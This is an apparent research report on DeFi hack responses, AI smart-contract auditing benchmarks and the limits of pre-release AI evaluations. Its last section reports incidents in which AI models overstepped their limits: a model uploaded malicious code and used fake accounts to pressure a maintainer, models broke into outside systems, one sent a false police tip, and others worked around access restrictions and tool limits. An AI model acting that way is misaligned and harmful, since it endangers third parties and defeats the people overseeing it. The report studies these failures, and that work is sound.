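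The freeze didn't return the money, because only the thief could sign for it. Cetus asked for a vote on an upgrade that would let a chosen address act for the thief's accounts in two specified transactions. Votes were weighted by stake, the tokens that holders commit to a validator. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, excluded its own stake from the vote. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The money went to a multisig wallet that needed four of six keys to release it, and Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec held two keys each. In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compares the decision to the one that returned The DAO's money and split Ethereum.

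The blockchain Cronos went further and reversed all transactions made after an attack began. On 30 August 2026 an attacker drove up the price of TONIC, the thinly traded token of the lending protocol Tectonic, and borrowed $120.4 million against it. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that the Cronos team identified the attack after about 36 minutes. Validators halted the network more than an hour later and restarted it from the last block before the attack. This reversed about $111.2 million of the borrowing, but the attacker had already moved $9.19 million to other networks.

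The rollback also erased 1 hour and 54 minutes of transactions that had nothing to do with the theft. If a user had sent tokens to an exchange during that time, sold them and withdrawn the proceeds elsewhere, the rollback would have left the user with both the tokens and the money, and the exchange with a loss. More than a week after the attack, Cronos was still working with exchanges and bridges to reconcile their records.

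White writes in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that halting the network was relatively easy because Cronos has few validators, many of them controlled by the exchange Crypto.com. Some critics took the halt as proof that Cronos was not decentralized. Others objected to stopping a whole blockchain over a flaw in one protocol.

A freeze or rollback can't help until someone notices the theft. On 25 June 2026 an attacker exploited Nomic, a bridge for bitcoin, to create 40.65 nBTC on the exchange Osmosis. Each nBTC was supposed to be backed by one bitcoin held by Nomic, but these were backed by nothing. Osmosis took 74 days to notice (Harrison, 2026, *Osmosis took 74 days to discover 40-BTC Nomic exploit*). Nomic's developers appeared to have abandoned the project, and its public code had not changed in two years.

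Osmosis discovered the theft only because Nomic's halt led the exchange to check its holdings. By then 36% of allBTC, its pooled bitcoin token, was unbacked, and the thief had cashed out about $1 million. Osmosis could still freeze 22.65 allBTC, more than half of the stolen amount, after ten weeks, but only because the thief had not moved it. A daily comparison of the tokens in circulation with the bitcoin held would probably have exposed the shortfall within a day.

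A quick freeze can fail too. After the Balancer theft, the blockchain Sonic froze suspected accounts within two hours. Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the funds were lost anyway, because the freeze blocked direct transfers but not transfers that the thief had authorised another account to make.

### Powers that thieves can use

Anyone who gains control of a protocol's emergency powers can turn them against its users. The attackers who robbed Drift used its Security Council's powers this way. On the blockchain Neutron, an attacker bought control. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that $20,200 of voting tokens was enough to take over two applications holding $9.5 million. Validators then used their own powers to limit the damage, pausing Neutron and, for about 24 hours, the much larger Cosmos Hub network, but $1.8 million was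 already gone.

Elem and Talmon express the trade-off as a formula. For a single type of attack it is:

Expected cost = C + p × (T × D + B)

Here C is the ongoing cost of giving someone the power, p is the chance of an attack, T is the time needed to contain it, D is the loss per unit of time, and B is the disruption to everyone else.

Suppose a protocol holds $100 million, has a 2% chance of an attack each year and would lose $1 million a minute during an attack. If only a vote can stop the attack, the whole $100 million will be gone before the vote passes, so the expected loss is $2 million a year. If key holders can stop it in 30 minutes, at a cost of $1 million in disruption, the expected loss is 2% of $31 million, or $620,000 a year. Giving them that power is worthwhile unless its standing cost exceeds the difference of $1.38 million a year. If a thief could use stolen keys to empty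 the protocol, a yearly chance of about 1.4% of such a theft would cancel the benefit.

The numbers are invented, and Elem and Talmon warn that designers can't measure several of these costs with confidence. The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily. If a theft takes a single transaction, a faster response saves nothing, but the protocol still bears the standing cost.

Developers can reduce that risk by giving the key holders less power. A thief who steals a key that can only pause a protocol can lock up the deposits but can't take them. Even an honest key holder can hurt users by pausing, for example if borrowers can't repay their loans while the value of their collateral falls. StakeWise used a seven-member multisig to recover $20.7 million after the Balancer theft, then started a vote to give up that power. Users would have less reason to fear the multisig, but its members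 couldn't recover stolen funds again.

Many users may not know that such powers exist. Bybit's security lab examined 166 blockchains and found that 16 could freeze funds (Bybit, 2025). Another 19 could do so with small changes, according to Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*. One of the networks, VeChain, objected that its validators could block accounts only because the community had voted for it, not because one administrator held a key.

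### Bounties and payouts

A bug bounty can prevent a loss after an audit has missed a flaw, if an honest researcher finds it before a thief does. In October 2021 Gerhard Wagner reported a flaw through the bounty platform Immunefi in a bridge run by the blockchain Polygon. The flaw would have let someone repeat the same withdrawal many times, and it put about $850 million at risk. Polygon repaired it before anyone exploited it and paid Wagner $2 million. The available studies have not reliably measured how many hacks bounties prevent overall. The repair that follows a bounty report can add a new flaw, as it did at Euler.

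Payouts from insurers and auditors shift some of the loss away from depositors but don't reduce it. Sherlock's $4.5 million payment to Euler was small compared with the theft, and insurance premiums are due whether or not a theft occurs. An insurer also can't safely treat clients that share code as separate risks, because a flaw in a library like the one Cetus used could produce claims from several exchanges at once.

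Cetus covered part of its remaining shortfall with $7 million of reserves and a $30 million loan from the Sui Foundation, according to the news site Unchained. When the exchange reopened, its pools had recovered between 85% and 99% of their value. Cetus promised the rest in its own tokens, so full compensation depended partly on whether investors still valued the exchange.

### Why two checks can be no better than one

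Extra safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If two reviewers each miss one flaw in five and their misses are independent, both will miss the same flaw only one time in 25 on average (1/5 × 1/5). If they use the same methods and miss the same flaws, the second review catches nothing new and one flaw in five still gets through.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share m of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a flaw is:

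m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or about one flaw in eight. So a moderate overlap in what the reviewers miss triples the number of flaws that get past both.

A withdrawal limit complements an audit well because it can work against an attack that no auditor imagined, whereas a second audit is more likely to repeat the mistakes of the first. A pause and a freeze can fail together because both depend on someone noticing the theft. Neither could have helped at Nomic during the 74 days before anyone did. After the Balancer theft, Trail of Bits recommended monitoring and secondary controls as well as better testing.

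A safeguard that takes several steps works only if every step works. Pausing a protocol in time, for example, requires an alarm, someone ready to respond and a working pause function. If each is available 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three are available only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In the Balancer hack, the alarm and the response worked, but the older pools could no longer be paused.

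## How well do AI systems review smart contracts?

An AI agent can review a small project's code for a few dollars. The agent combines a language model with software that lets the model open files, run tools and check suspected flaws. In a comparison published in November 2026, a typical agent found 45% of the serious flaws that human auditors had reported in the same code, about twice the share in June. The agents also found serious flaws that the auditors had missed, but all of them together overlooked two critical ones.

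In most tests of AI reviewers, researchers choose code with known flaws and hide the list of flaws from the agent. The agent writes a report, and a judge, usually another AI model, decides which of the listed flaws the report identifies. The agent's recall score is the share of listed flaws it found, which equals its true recall only if the list is complete. Its precision is the share of its reported flaws that are on the list. An agent that flagged every line could have high recall but very low precision.

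### Eight audits without the auditors

Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes the November comparison, which used eight audits that the firm Dedaub had completed before it began using AI in its work. Two to four people had spent 4 to 30 working days on each audit. Six projects were in Solidity, one was in Move and one was for the TON blockchain. The reports listed 61 flaws of critical, high or medium severity.

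The agents reviewed the same code without seeing the reports. Some set-ups used a leading model with one short prompt. Others used long pipelines that mapped the protocol, searched for flaws in parallel and tried to prove each one before reporting it.

The six Solidity projects had 22 of the serious flaws. The median set-up found 45% of them, up from 23% in June, and the best found 60%, up from 40%. Together, the agents found 73%, up from 59%. Most of the gain came from the models themselves. A single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra beat the full pipelines from four months earlier.

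The agents did much worse on the project written in Move, the language also used for Cetus. Together they found 9 of its 28 serious flaws, up from 3. In the other seven audits, they found 23 of 33, or 70%. The Move project accounts for 19 of the 29 flaws that no agent found.

Reviewing 10,000 lines of code cost $13 to $22 with a single prompt and about $756 with the heaviest pipeline. Even $756 is a small fraction of what a firm charges for a typical DeFi audit. The pipeline had the best score, but Dedaub had rerun it on only four of the Solidity projects.

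### What the human auditors had missed

Dedaub also checked the agents' most severe findings that were not in its own reports. Sixteen were real, serious flaws that its auditors had missed.

| Severity | In the auditors' reports | Of those, also found by an agent | Found only by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 16 |

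These counts allow a rare estimate of how much human auditors miss. The auditors found 61 flaws and the agents found 48, with 32 in common, for a total of 77 different flaws. The capture-recapture formula estimates the full number at 61 × 48 / 32, or about 92, so roughly 15 serious flaws may remain undiscovered. On that estimate, the auditors found about two thirds of the serious flaws and the agents together found about half. For critical and high-severity flaws alone, the estimated total is about 25, of which the auditors found 22.

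Both groups' true recall is probably lower than estimated, because people and models may miss some of the same flaws. Dedaub also reviewed only the ten most severe findings from each agent on each project, so the agents may have found more than 16 new flaws. The estimate covers one firm's work on eight projects, and the same firm decided which new findings were real.

The agents seem much better at finding severe flaws, since they found 17 of the 22 flaws rated critical or high in the reports but only 15 of the 39 rated medium. Mansouri says the medium flaws they missed tend to involve business logic, accounting and the protocol's own specification. The difficult Move project may explain part of the difference if most of its flaws were medium.

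### From 46% to 81% on one benchmark

The best-known test of AI reviewers is EVMbench, which OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the auditor OtterSec released in February 2026. It contains 120 serious flaws from 40 audits, mostly contests on the platform Code4rena. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 found the largest share of these flaws, 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* reports that some agents stopped after finding one flaw instead of finishing the audit.

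*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test in late February and early March with 26 combinations of model, software and effort setting. Opus 4.6 again came first, finding 57 of the 120 flaws. By April the security firm Nethermind had built a specialised reviewer that found 80, according to its *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026).

In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) then tested models available at the end of May. They ran each agent twice, once alone and once with access to 83 "skills", which are folders of written auditing instructions. With access, GPT-5.5 read at least one skill in every audit and found 97 flaws, up from 79 without.

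| Test | Best reviewer | Flaws found, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Peng and colleagues, March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 (47.5%) |
| Nethermind, April | AuditAgent | 80 (67%) |
| Gao and colleagues, models of May | GPT-5.5 | 79 (66%) |
| The same, with written guides | GPT-5.5 | 97 (81%) |

A score of 81% is more impressive than it may seem, because a contest's list pools the findings of everyone who took part, and an individual contestant may find only a few of the listed flaws. But the list omits any real flaw that every contestant missed, and an agent gets no credit for finding one, so EVMbench can't measure whether AI reviewers find what human reviewers overlook.

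### Contracts that thieves had already robbed

Tests based on real thefts avoid one of these problems, because a thief has shown that the flaw matters. Peng and colleagues collected 22 incidents that happened after mid-February 2026, too late for the models to have learned about them in training. Opus 4.6 found the exploited flaw in 13 of the 20 incidents for which it had a valid result. GPT-5.3-Codex found 13 of 22 at its best setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, 6 of 20.

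Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran Anthropic's December 2025 test, SCONE-bench, on 405 smart contracts that had been robbed. They report that ten AI models together produced working attacks on 207 of them (51%) in a simulator. Claude Opus 4.5, given several attempts at each, succeeded on 13 of 20 thefts that took place after its training data ended.

The two tests gave different results on whether models can exploit a flaw as well as identify it. In Peng and colleagues' test, none of the five agents asked to carry out an attack succeeded on any of the 22 incidents, although an older model had succeeded on most of the recent cases in SCONE-bench. The tests gave the models different information and numbers of attempts, so an agent's failure in one set-up is weak evidence that its model can't do the task.

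*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores on a stricter test, which used 541 past thefts and required agents to name both the faulty function and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 37.5%. It named the right function in 51% of cases and the right type in 56%. Naming the right function helps a client even if the type is wrong, so the overall score probably understates how useful the reports were.

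None of these three studies separates audited contracts from the rest. Their results show that AI can find flaws that reached users, but not how often it finds flaws that auditors missed. Dedaub's 16 extra flaws are better evidence on that point.

### Seen answers, wrong answers and false alarms

Models may have seen EVMbench's answers in training, since about 36 of its 40 projects date from before August 2025 and their audit reports were public. OpenZeppelin (2026) points out that cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up a report but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Nobody has measured how much this raised the scores. Opus 4.6 did better on the 22 new incidents than on the old contests, so memory can't fully explain its results, although flaws that attackers have already exploited may also be easier to find.

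Dedaub's comparison could have the same problem. The firm publishes audit reports on its website, and if these eight were among them, newer models may have been trained on them. Part of the improvement since June could then come from memorization.

A benchmark's answers can also be wrong. OpenZeppelin checked only EVMbench's most recent projects, which the models were least likely to have seen, and concluded that at least four of the flaws listed as high severity don't exist. In one case, the contract's version of Solidity automatically blocks the arithmetic error that the listed attack depends on. A reviewer would lose points for correctly leaving out such a flaw. OpenZeppelin sells audits and was developing its own AI tools, but anyone can check its technical objections against the code.

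Easy tests are misleading too. In 2025 Wei and colleagues reported 100% accuracy for their AI system on common collections of flawed contracts. Less than a year later, the best models found fewer than half of the flaws in the real projects in EVMbench.

Most of these scores don't reflect false alarms. An agent can report hundreds of nonexistent flaws without lowering its recall. Gao and colleagues also measured precision, the share of reported findings that match a listed flaw. With the guides, 97 of GPT-5.5's 293 findings matched (33%). Without guides, 62 of Opus 4.8's 308 findings matched (20%). For the weaker open model GLM-5.1, 36 of 298 matched (12%).

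An AI agent's finding can be real even if it isn't in the human auditors' report. Of the ten most severe findings from each of Dedaub's agents, an average of 4.5 were in that report and 1.1 were serious flaws that the auditors had missed. So about one in five of the findings missing from the report was a serious flaw.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 report an average of seven or eight findings per project, which a person can check easily enough. Other tools report many more. Nethermind says that a validation step reduced its tool's false alarms from 3,230 to 798. If those 798 came from the 40 EVMbench projects, developers would still have to dismiss about 20 false alarms per project to find two real flaws. The Ethereum Foundation's *Triage is the product* (2026) calls the output of such searches "confident-sounding noise" and advises teams to set a standard that a suspicion must meet before it counts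 as a finding.

Small differences between models mean little because most studies ran each set-up only once. Opus 4.8 found 62 flaws without access to the guides and 64 with access, but it never opened a guide, so the difference came from chance. Samples are also small: the typical result on Dedaub's Solidity projects was 10 flaws found out of 22, which is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 68%.

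Rankings also change from test to test, so a client can't safely choose a reviewer from one ranking. In Peng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools came second of 26 on the contest flaws and last of eight on the real incidents. Running the same model in different software changed its score by up to 5 percentage points, and more computing effort sometimes lowered the score.

### Flaws that no model finds

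All eight set-ups missed the flaw in four of the 22 real incidents, and only one set-up found the flaw in another five. All or nearly all of the set-ups found the flaw in six others. These easy flaws mostly involved one function with faulty arithmetic or control flow. The hard ones typically involved several contracts, or an assumption about how another protocol would behave.

This concentration is much greater than chance would produce. The eight set-ups used five different models, which had miss rates from 35% to 70% at their best settings. If those misses had been independent, all five models would have missed the same flaw in about one incident in 39, or an expected 0.6 of the 22 incidents, but they did so in at least four.

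The contest flaws show the same pattern. None of the 26 set-ups found either of two serious flaws in Sequence, a wallet whose contracts check signatures under complicated rules. Opus 4.6, the best reviewer in the study, wrote that one of the affected components was secure. A false assurance can do more harm than saying nothing, because a developer or auditor who trusts it may not check that component again.

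Every set-up also missed a flaw in the lending protocol Abracadabra, whose code rounded a number in the wrong direction. Balancer's human auditors had been unable to judge the danger of the same general kind of mistake. People and models may therefore share some weaknesses as reviewers, perhaps because both have difficulty working out how a tiny error could grow.

Models from different companies can miss the same flaws. In *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026), which scores reviewers separately for each type of flaw, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both found none of the flaws of one type. A partial version of the study's own tool found a third of them, though about nine in ten of its warnings were wrong. A method that makes many mistakes can still be useful as a second reviewer if its mistakes differ from the first reviewer's.

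### What a second AI review adds

Two independent reviewers who each find 45% of the flaws would together find about 70%, and five would find 95%. Dedaub's whole collection of agents found 73% on the Solidity projects, little more than two independent reviewers would have. The eight set-ups that reviewed the 22 incidents found about 50% each on average and 82% together, as much as two or three independent reviewers would have.

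A second AI review is still useful, since going from 45% to 73% means finding 16 of the 22 flaws instead of 10. But each further review probably finds fewer new flaws, and each brings its own false alarms.

Running the same model in different software may not change its reviews much. Gao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three agent programs, which found 32, 34 and 34 of the 120 flaws. Those totals don't show whether the three programs found the same flaws, but they suggest that the result depends mostly on the model. Products from different companies may also run the same model, so a buyer who wants a different opinion has to ask which model each product uses.

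People and models complement each other better, at least in Dedaub's data. The agents found 16 serious flaws that the auditors missed, raising the auditors' total of 61 by about a quarter. The auditors found 29 that the agents missed, raising the agents' total of 48 by 60%. The auditors had worked without AI, so its errors couldn't influence them. A team that starts with a model's report might find fewer flaws of its own.

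### AI in working audits

Audit firms report that their AI tools have found several serious flaws in real projects. Kocakulak reports in *Where AI Belongs in a Security Audit* that Nethermind's AuditAgent found, on its first pass, a misplaced parenthesis that had been in live code for more than a year and that several security reviews had missed. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes a critical flaw that the firm's AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs. The developers have since fixed the flaw, which let someone forge a result that the library was supposed to verify.

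The firms reported these successes themselves, and firms rarely publish the flaws their tools missed. Zellic (2025) likewise says that its AI auditor, V12, detects flaws that earlier audits missed and that led to real thefts, but it gives selected examples rather than a success rate.

Trail of Bits uses AI to build better tools for its auditors as well as to read code. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the firm prepared to audit Miden, a new system with its own programming language and almost no developer tools. Over six months, AI agents built a decompiler, a static analyser and a mathematical model of the system. The tools exposed an unchecked input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. The work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library are correct.

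Such proofs are less vulnerable to a model's false confidence because a separate program checks each step. If proofs took less work, auditors could check many more properties, but someone would still have to think of the right ones, which is where Certora's work on Balancer fell short.

AI could also widen the scope of reviews. zkSecurity reports that the first two known attacks on live systems of one kind, in 2026, succeeded because the developers had not completed the cryptographic set-up correctly. Audits usually exclude that step, but the firm says a very simple prompt detects the mistake. Gattermayer and colleagues found that most of the hacks of audited projects they studied exploited something outside the scope of every audit. An AI reviewer that receives only the files in scope would have the same limits as the auditors, but checking more files takes it very little extra work. It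 still can't inspect a signer's laptop or a supplier's servers unless someone gives it access.

### The Moonwell price

AI also makes mistakes when it writes contracts. In February 2026 the lending protocol Moonwell changed the settings of a price oracle, which then valued cbETH, a token that represents staked ether, at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. Traders and automated programs quickly exploited the false price, and borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH of collateral. Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million in debt that no collateral covered.

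Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a code change that one of Moonwell's main developers made with Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, attributes the loss to faulty code that the model helped write.

The model was probably only part of the cause. An auditor who first blamed Claude later said even senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025, when it mispriced a different token. Protos counts three oracle failures in six months. Comparing the new price with the market price before the change went live would have exposed the error of more than 99.9%,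 whoever wrote the code.

The Moonwell case is evidence about how well AI writes smart contracts, not how well it reviews them. The two tasks could become harder to separate if developers use the same model for both, because the model may repeat a mistaken assumption when it checks the code.

### Repairing what AI finds

AI is not yet reliable at repairing the flaws that a review finds. Huang and colleagues asked AI agents to patch contracts, telling them which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had. They then replayed the original attack and a sample of ordinary users' transactions. GPT-5.5 blocked the attack in 48% of cases, but only 23% of its patches also let all the ordinary transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 99% of the attacks, but mostly by blocking ordinary users too, and only 1% of its patches passed both tests.

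*Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (2026) cites other tests in which security patches often broke legitimate behaviour. Results were better on EVMbench, where GPT-5.2 repaired 90% of the flaws when it was told which mechanism was broken. But EVMbench checked the repairs against each project's existing tests, which may be less demanding than real use.

Developers can't repair many smart contracts after deployment. Only 153 of the 541 hacked contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection used an upgradeable proxy. For most of the others, even a perfect warning after launch would have left developers with few options beyond asking users to withdraw their money. AI review is therefore most useful before deployment, when developers can still change the code.

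### A first filter, or better than most auditors?

Peng and colleagues recommend using AI as a first filter. The agent removes the common flaws, and auditors spend their time on the parts that require knowledge of the particular protocol. This fits the evidence that models reliably find simple flaws, and it saves expensive auditor time. But auditors might skip code the agent has marked as secure.

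The German security firm SRLabs uses the opposite order. According to SRLabs' *Enhancing our code audits with AI*, about 80% of its AI tools' findings in 2025 were false, so its auditors finish their own review before they consult a model. This keeps the two reviews independent, but people still have to find the easy flaws. A firm could get some of both benefits by having one auditor work from the AI's report and another without it.

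Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, wrote in May 2026 that coding agents are "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities", as quoted by Gao and colleagues. Zellic's *Introducing V12* claimed in 2025 that the firm's tool matched or exceeded most junior auditors and some audit firms, but was no substitute for an audit.

The claim is plausible for many individual reviewers. An agent that finds 81% of the flaws that a contest's entrants found together has probably beaten most of them, and it costs far less than a week of an auditor's time. But no study has tested typical auditors and current models on the same code under the same conditions. In Dedaub's comparison, a good team of human auditors found 61 of the 77 known flaws, while all the agents together found 48. That count somewhat favours the auditors, since Dedaub examined only the agents' top findings. Dedaub also sells human audits,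 although it published evidence of flaws its own auditors missed.

Mansouri argues that AI suits bug bounties better than audits. A bounty hunter needs to find only one serious flaw in any protocol, while an auditor should find every serious flaw in a particular one. Suppose a contract has five serious flaws and a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each, independently. The reviewer will almost always find at least one, but will find all five only about a third of the time. Aráoz sees the same imbalance between thieves and defenders, since a thief also needs only one flaw.

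Developers may have some temporary protection if thieves search with the same models they do, because the thieves are then less likely to find flaws that those models miss. The next model release could end that protection. Between June and October 2026, the typical agent's recall on the same Solidity code roughly doubled, so an unchanged contract that passed an AI review in June could have failed one in October. At about $20 per 10,000 lines, a project can afford to repeat the review whenever a better model appears.

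## Do the same limits apply to tests of AI models before release?

Tests of AI models before release have some of the same limits as smart contract audits. They cover only part of what is deployed, they can go out of date, and a clean result is weak evidence about rare failures. AI evaluations also have their own problems, because a model may recognise a test and the harm it does can go unnoticed for months. Nobody can yet say how often these evaluations miss a dangerous flaw, since no public record matches failures to what the evaluators tested.

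### What evaluators do

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities and behaviour before the developer releases or uses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on two Claude models, shows the usual range of tests. Anthropic tested how the models behaved when users broke its rules, whether the models gamed the scoring of tasks, and how safely they wrote code and operated a computer. It also looked for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends.

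A contract auditor can read the code line by line. An AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can predict what the model will do by reading them. Evaluators therefore mostly sample its behaviour by giving it tasks, often in a simulated setting, and another AI model usually grades the results. Evaluators may also read the reasoning the tested model writes as it works.

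Unlike a smart contract, which can't lose anyone's money until it is on the blockchain, an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. This is one reason OpenAI now reviews its models in stages. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by the company in November 2026, requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI also writes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. Two months before that publication, it had paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

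### Tests that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a more serious incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a standard cybersecurity exercise. AISI had left internet access on deliberately and switched off some safety filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

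In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four similar cases from its own tests, covering seven runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. The same outside partner had built all four exercises. The case that worried Anthropic most again involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

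Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who objects to treating these incidents as one problem. AISI allowed internet access on purpose, Anthropic and Meta did so by accident, and OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

### The model and the system around it

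Evaluators often test a model by itself, but customers use a system that also includes instructions, tools, permissions and filters. Audited smart contracts have had losses because of a similar gap, when the problem lay outside the audit's scope. In an AI system, though, the untested parts may add protections as well as weaknesses.

Mythos 5 ran without filters in the AISI and Anthropic incidents. Anthropic later found that the filters on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three of its own main cases, and that those in its coding product would have blocked two. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, notes that the models AISI tested were not on sale in that form. A failure in such a test therefore doesn't prove that customers face the same danger. Customers may also connect the model to tools the evaluators never tried,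 so they could be at risk even if the test finds no problems.

In July 2026 a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

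The model, the instructions and the live website all contributed to that outcome. To catch the problem beforehand, a tester would have needed to try roughly this combination, and the number of possible combinations grows as quickly as it does for a contract's functions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of case, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool.

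The computing budget is also part of the system being tested. In a study listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI found that raising the usual cap on computation changed how capable an agent appeared and how difficult a task it could solve. A model that fails a dangerous task on a small budget may succeed for a customer who spends more.

### Changes after the test, and during the task

Developers often give outside evaluators an early version of a model. AISI, for example, tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. If the developer keeps training the model after the test, the evaluators' report describes a different version from the one released, just as Quantstamp's audit of Nomad described code that Nomad's developers had largely replaced.

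A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. Its product name can work like a proxy contract's address, because the developer can put a new model behind the same name. On Ethereum, outsiders can compare the live code with the audited version, as Tong did for Nomad. Customers of a hosted model can't do this, so they have to trust the developer about which version is running.

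Unlike contracts, models can also drift within a single task. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so in long tasks the software replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the summary in the AISI incident used words such as "persona" and "sim" for people and things that were real, and the model continued the task from that mistaken summary. They also found that Mythos 5 became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this.

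A short test that starts from scratch will not reach such a state. Balancer's auditors had a similar difficulty because the rounding error they knew about was dangerous only in a nearly empty pool.

### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Suppose a model fails at random on a share *p* of its tasks. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if a model with that failure rate would pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

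If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, its failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If customers gave it a million of these tasks a day, it could fail a thousand times daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

In one real example, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

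| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt | Main reason stated for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
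| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 had no failures, but by the 3/*n* rule their true failure rates could still be as high as 1% and 0.6%, respectively. Even these limits are too low if a model tends to do the same thing each time it repeats an exercise. If it always does the same thing, only the 100 different exercises count, and the limit for both models is 3%. The results of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 differ by only one run.

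The models' reasons for not attacking, shown in the last column, matter as much as the rates. Opus 5.5's stated reason was usually that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5's was usually that an attack would not work. A model that makes no attempts because it expects them to fail could start making them once it becomes more capable. OpenAI's two later models did make attempts, in 7% and 32% of runs, although their stated reasons for holding back had also changed.

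The bound also assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as the real ones. A model's overall failure rate is an average over situations:

*p* = *q*₁*f*₁ + *q*₂*f*₂ + …

Here *q* is the share of tasks that belong to each kind of situation and *f* is the chance of failure in it. Suppose the model always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the test tasks. Then 3,000 runs have a 97% chance of missing it. But an adversary who knows about the situation can create it every time, which makes the failure rate 100%. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to inputs that somebody picks on purpose, as thieves always do. The faulty check at Cetus never failed in ordinary trading, and the thief needed only one deposit of the wrong size.

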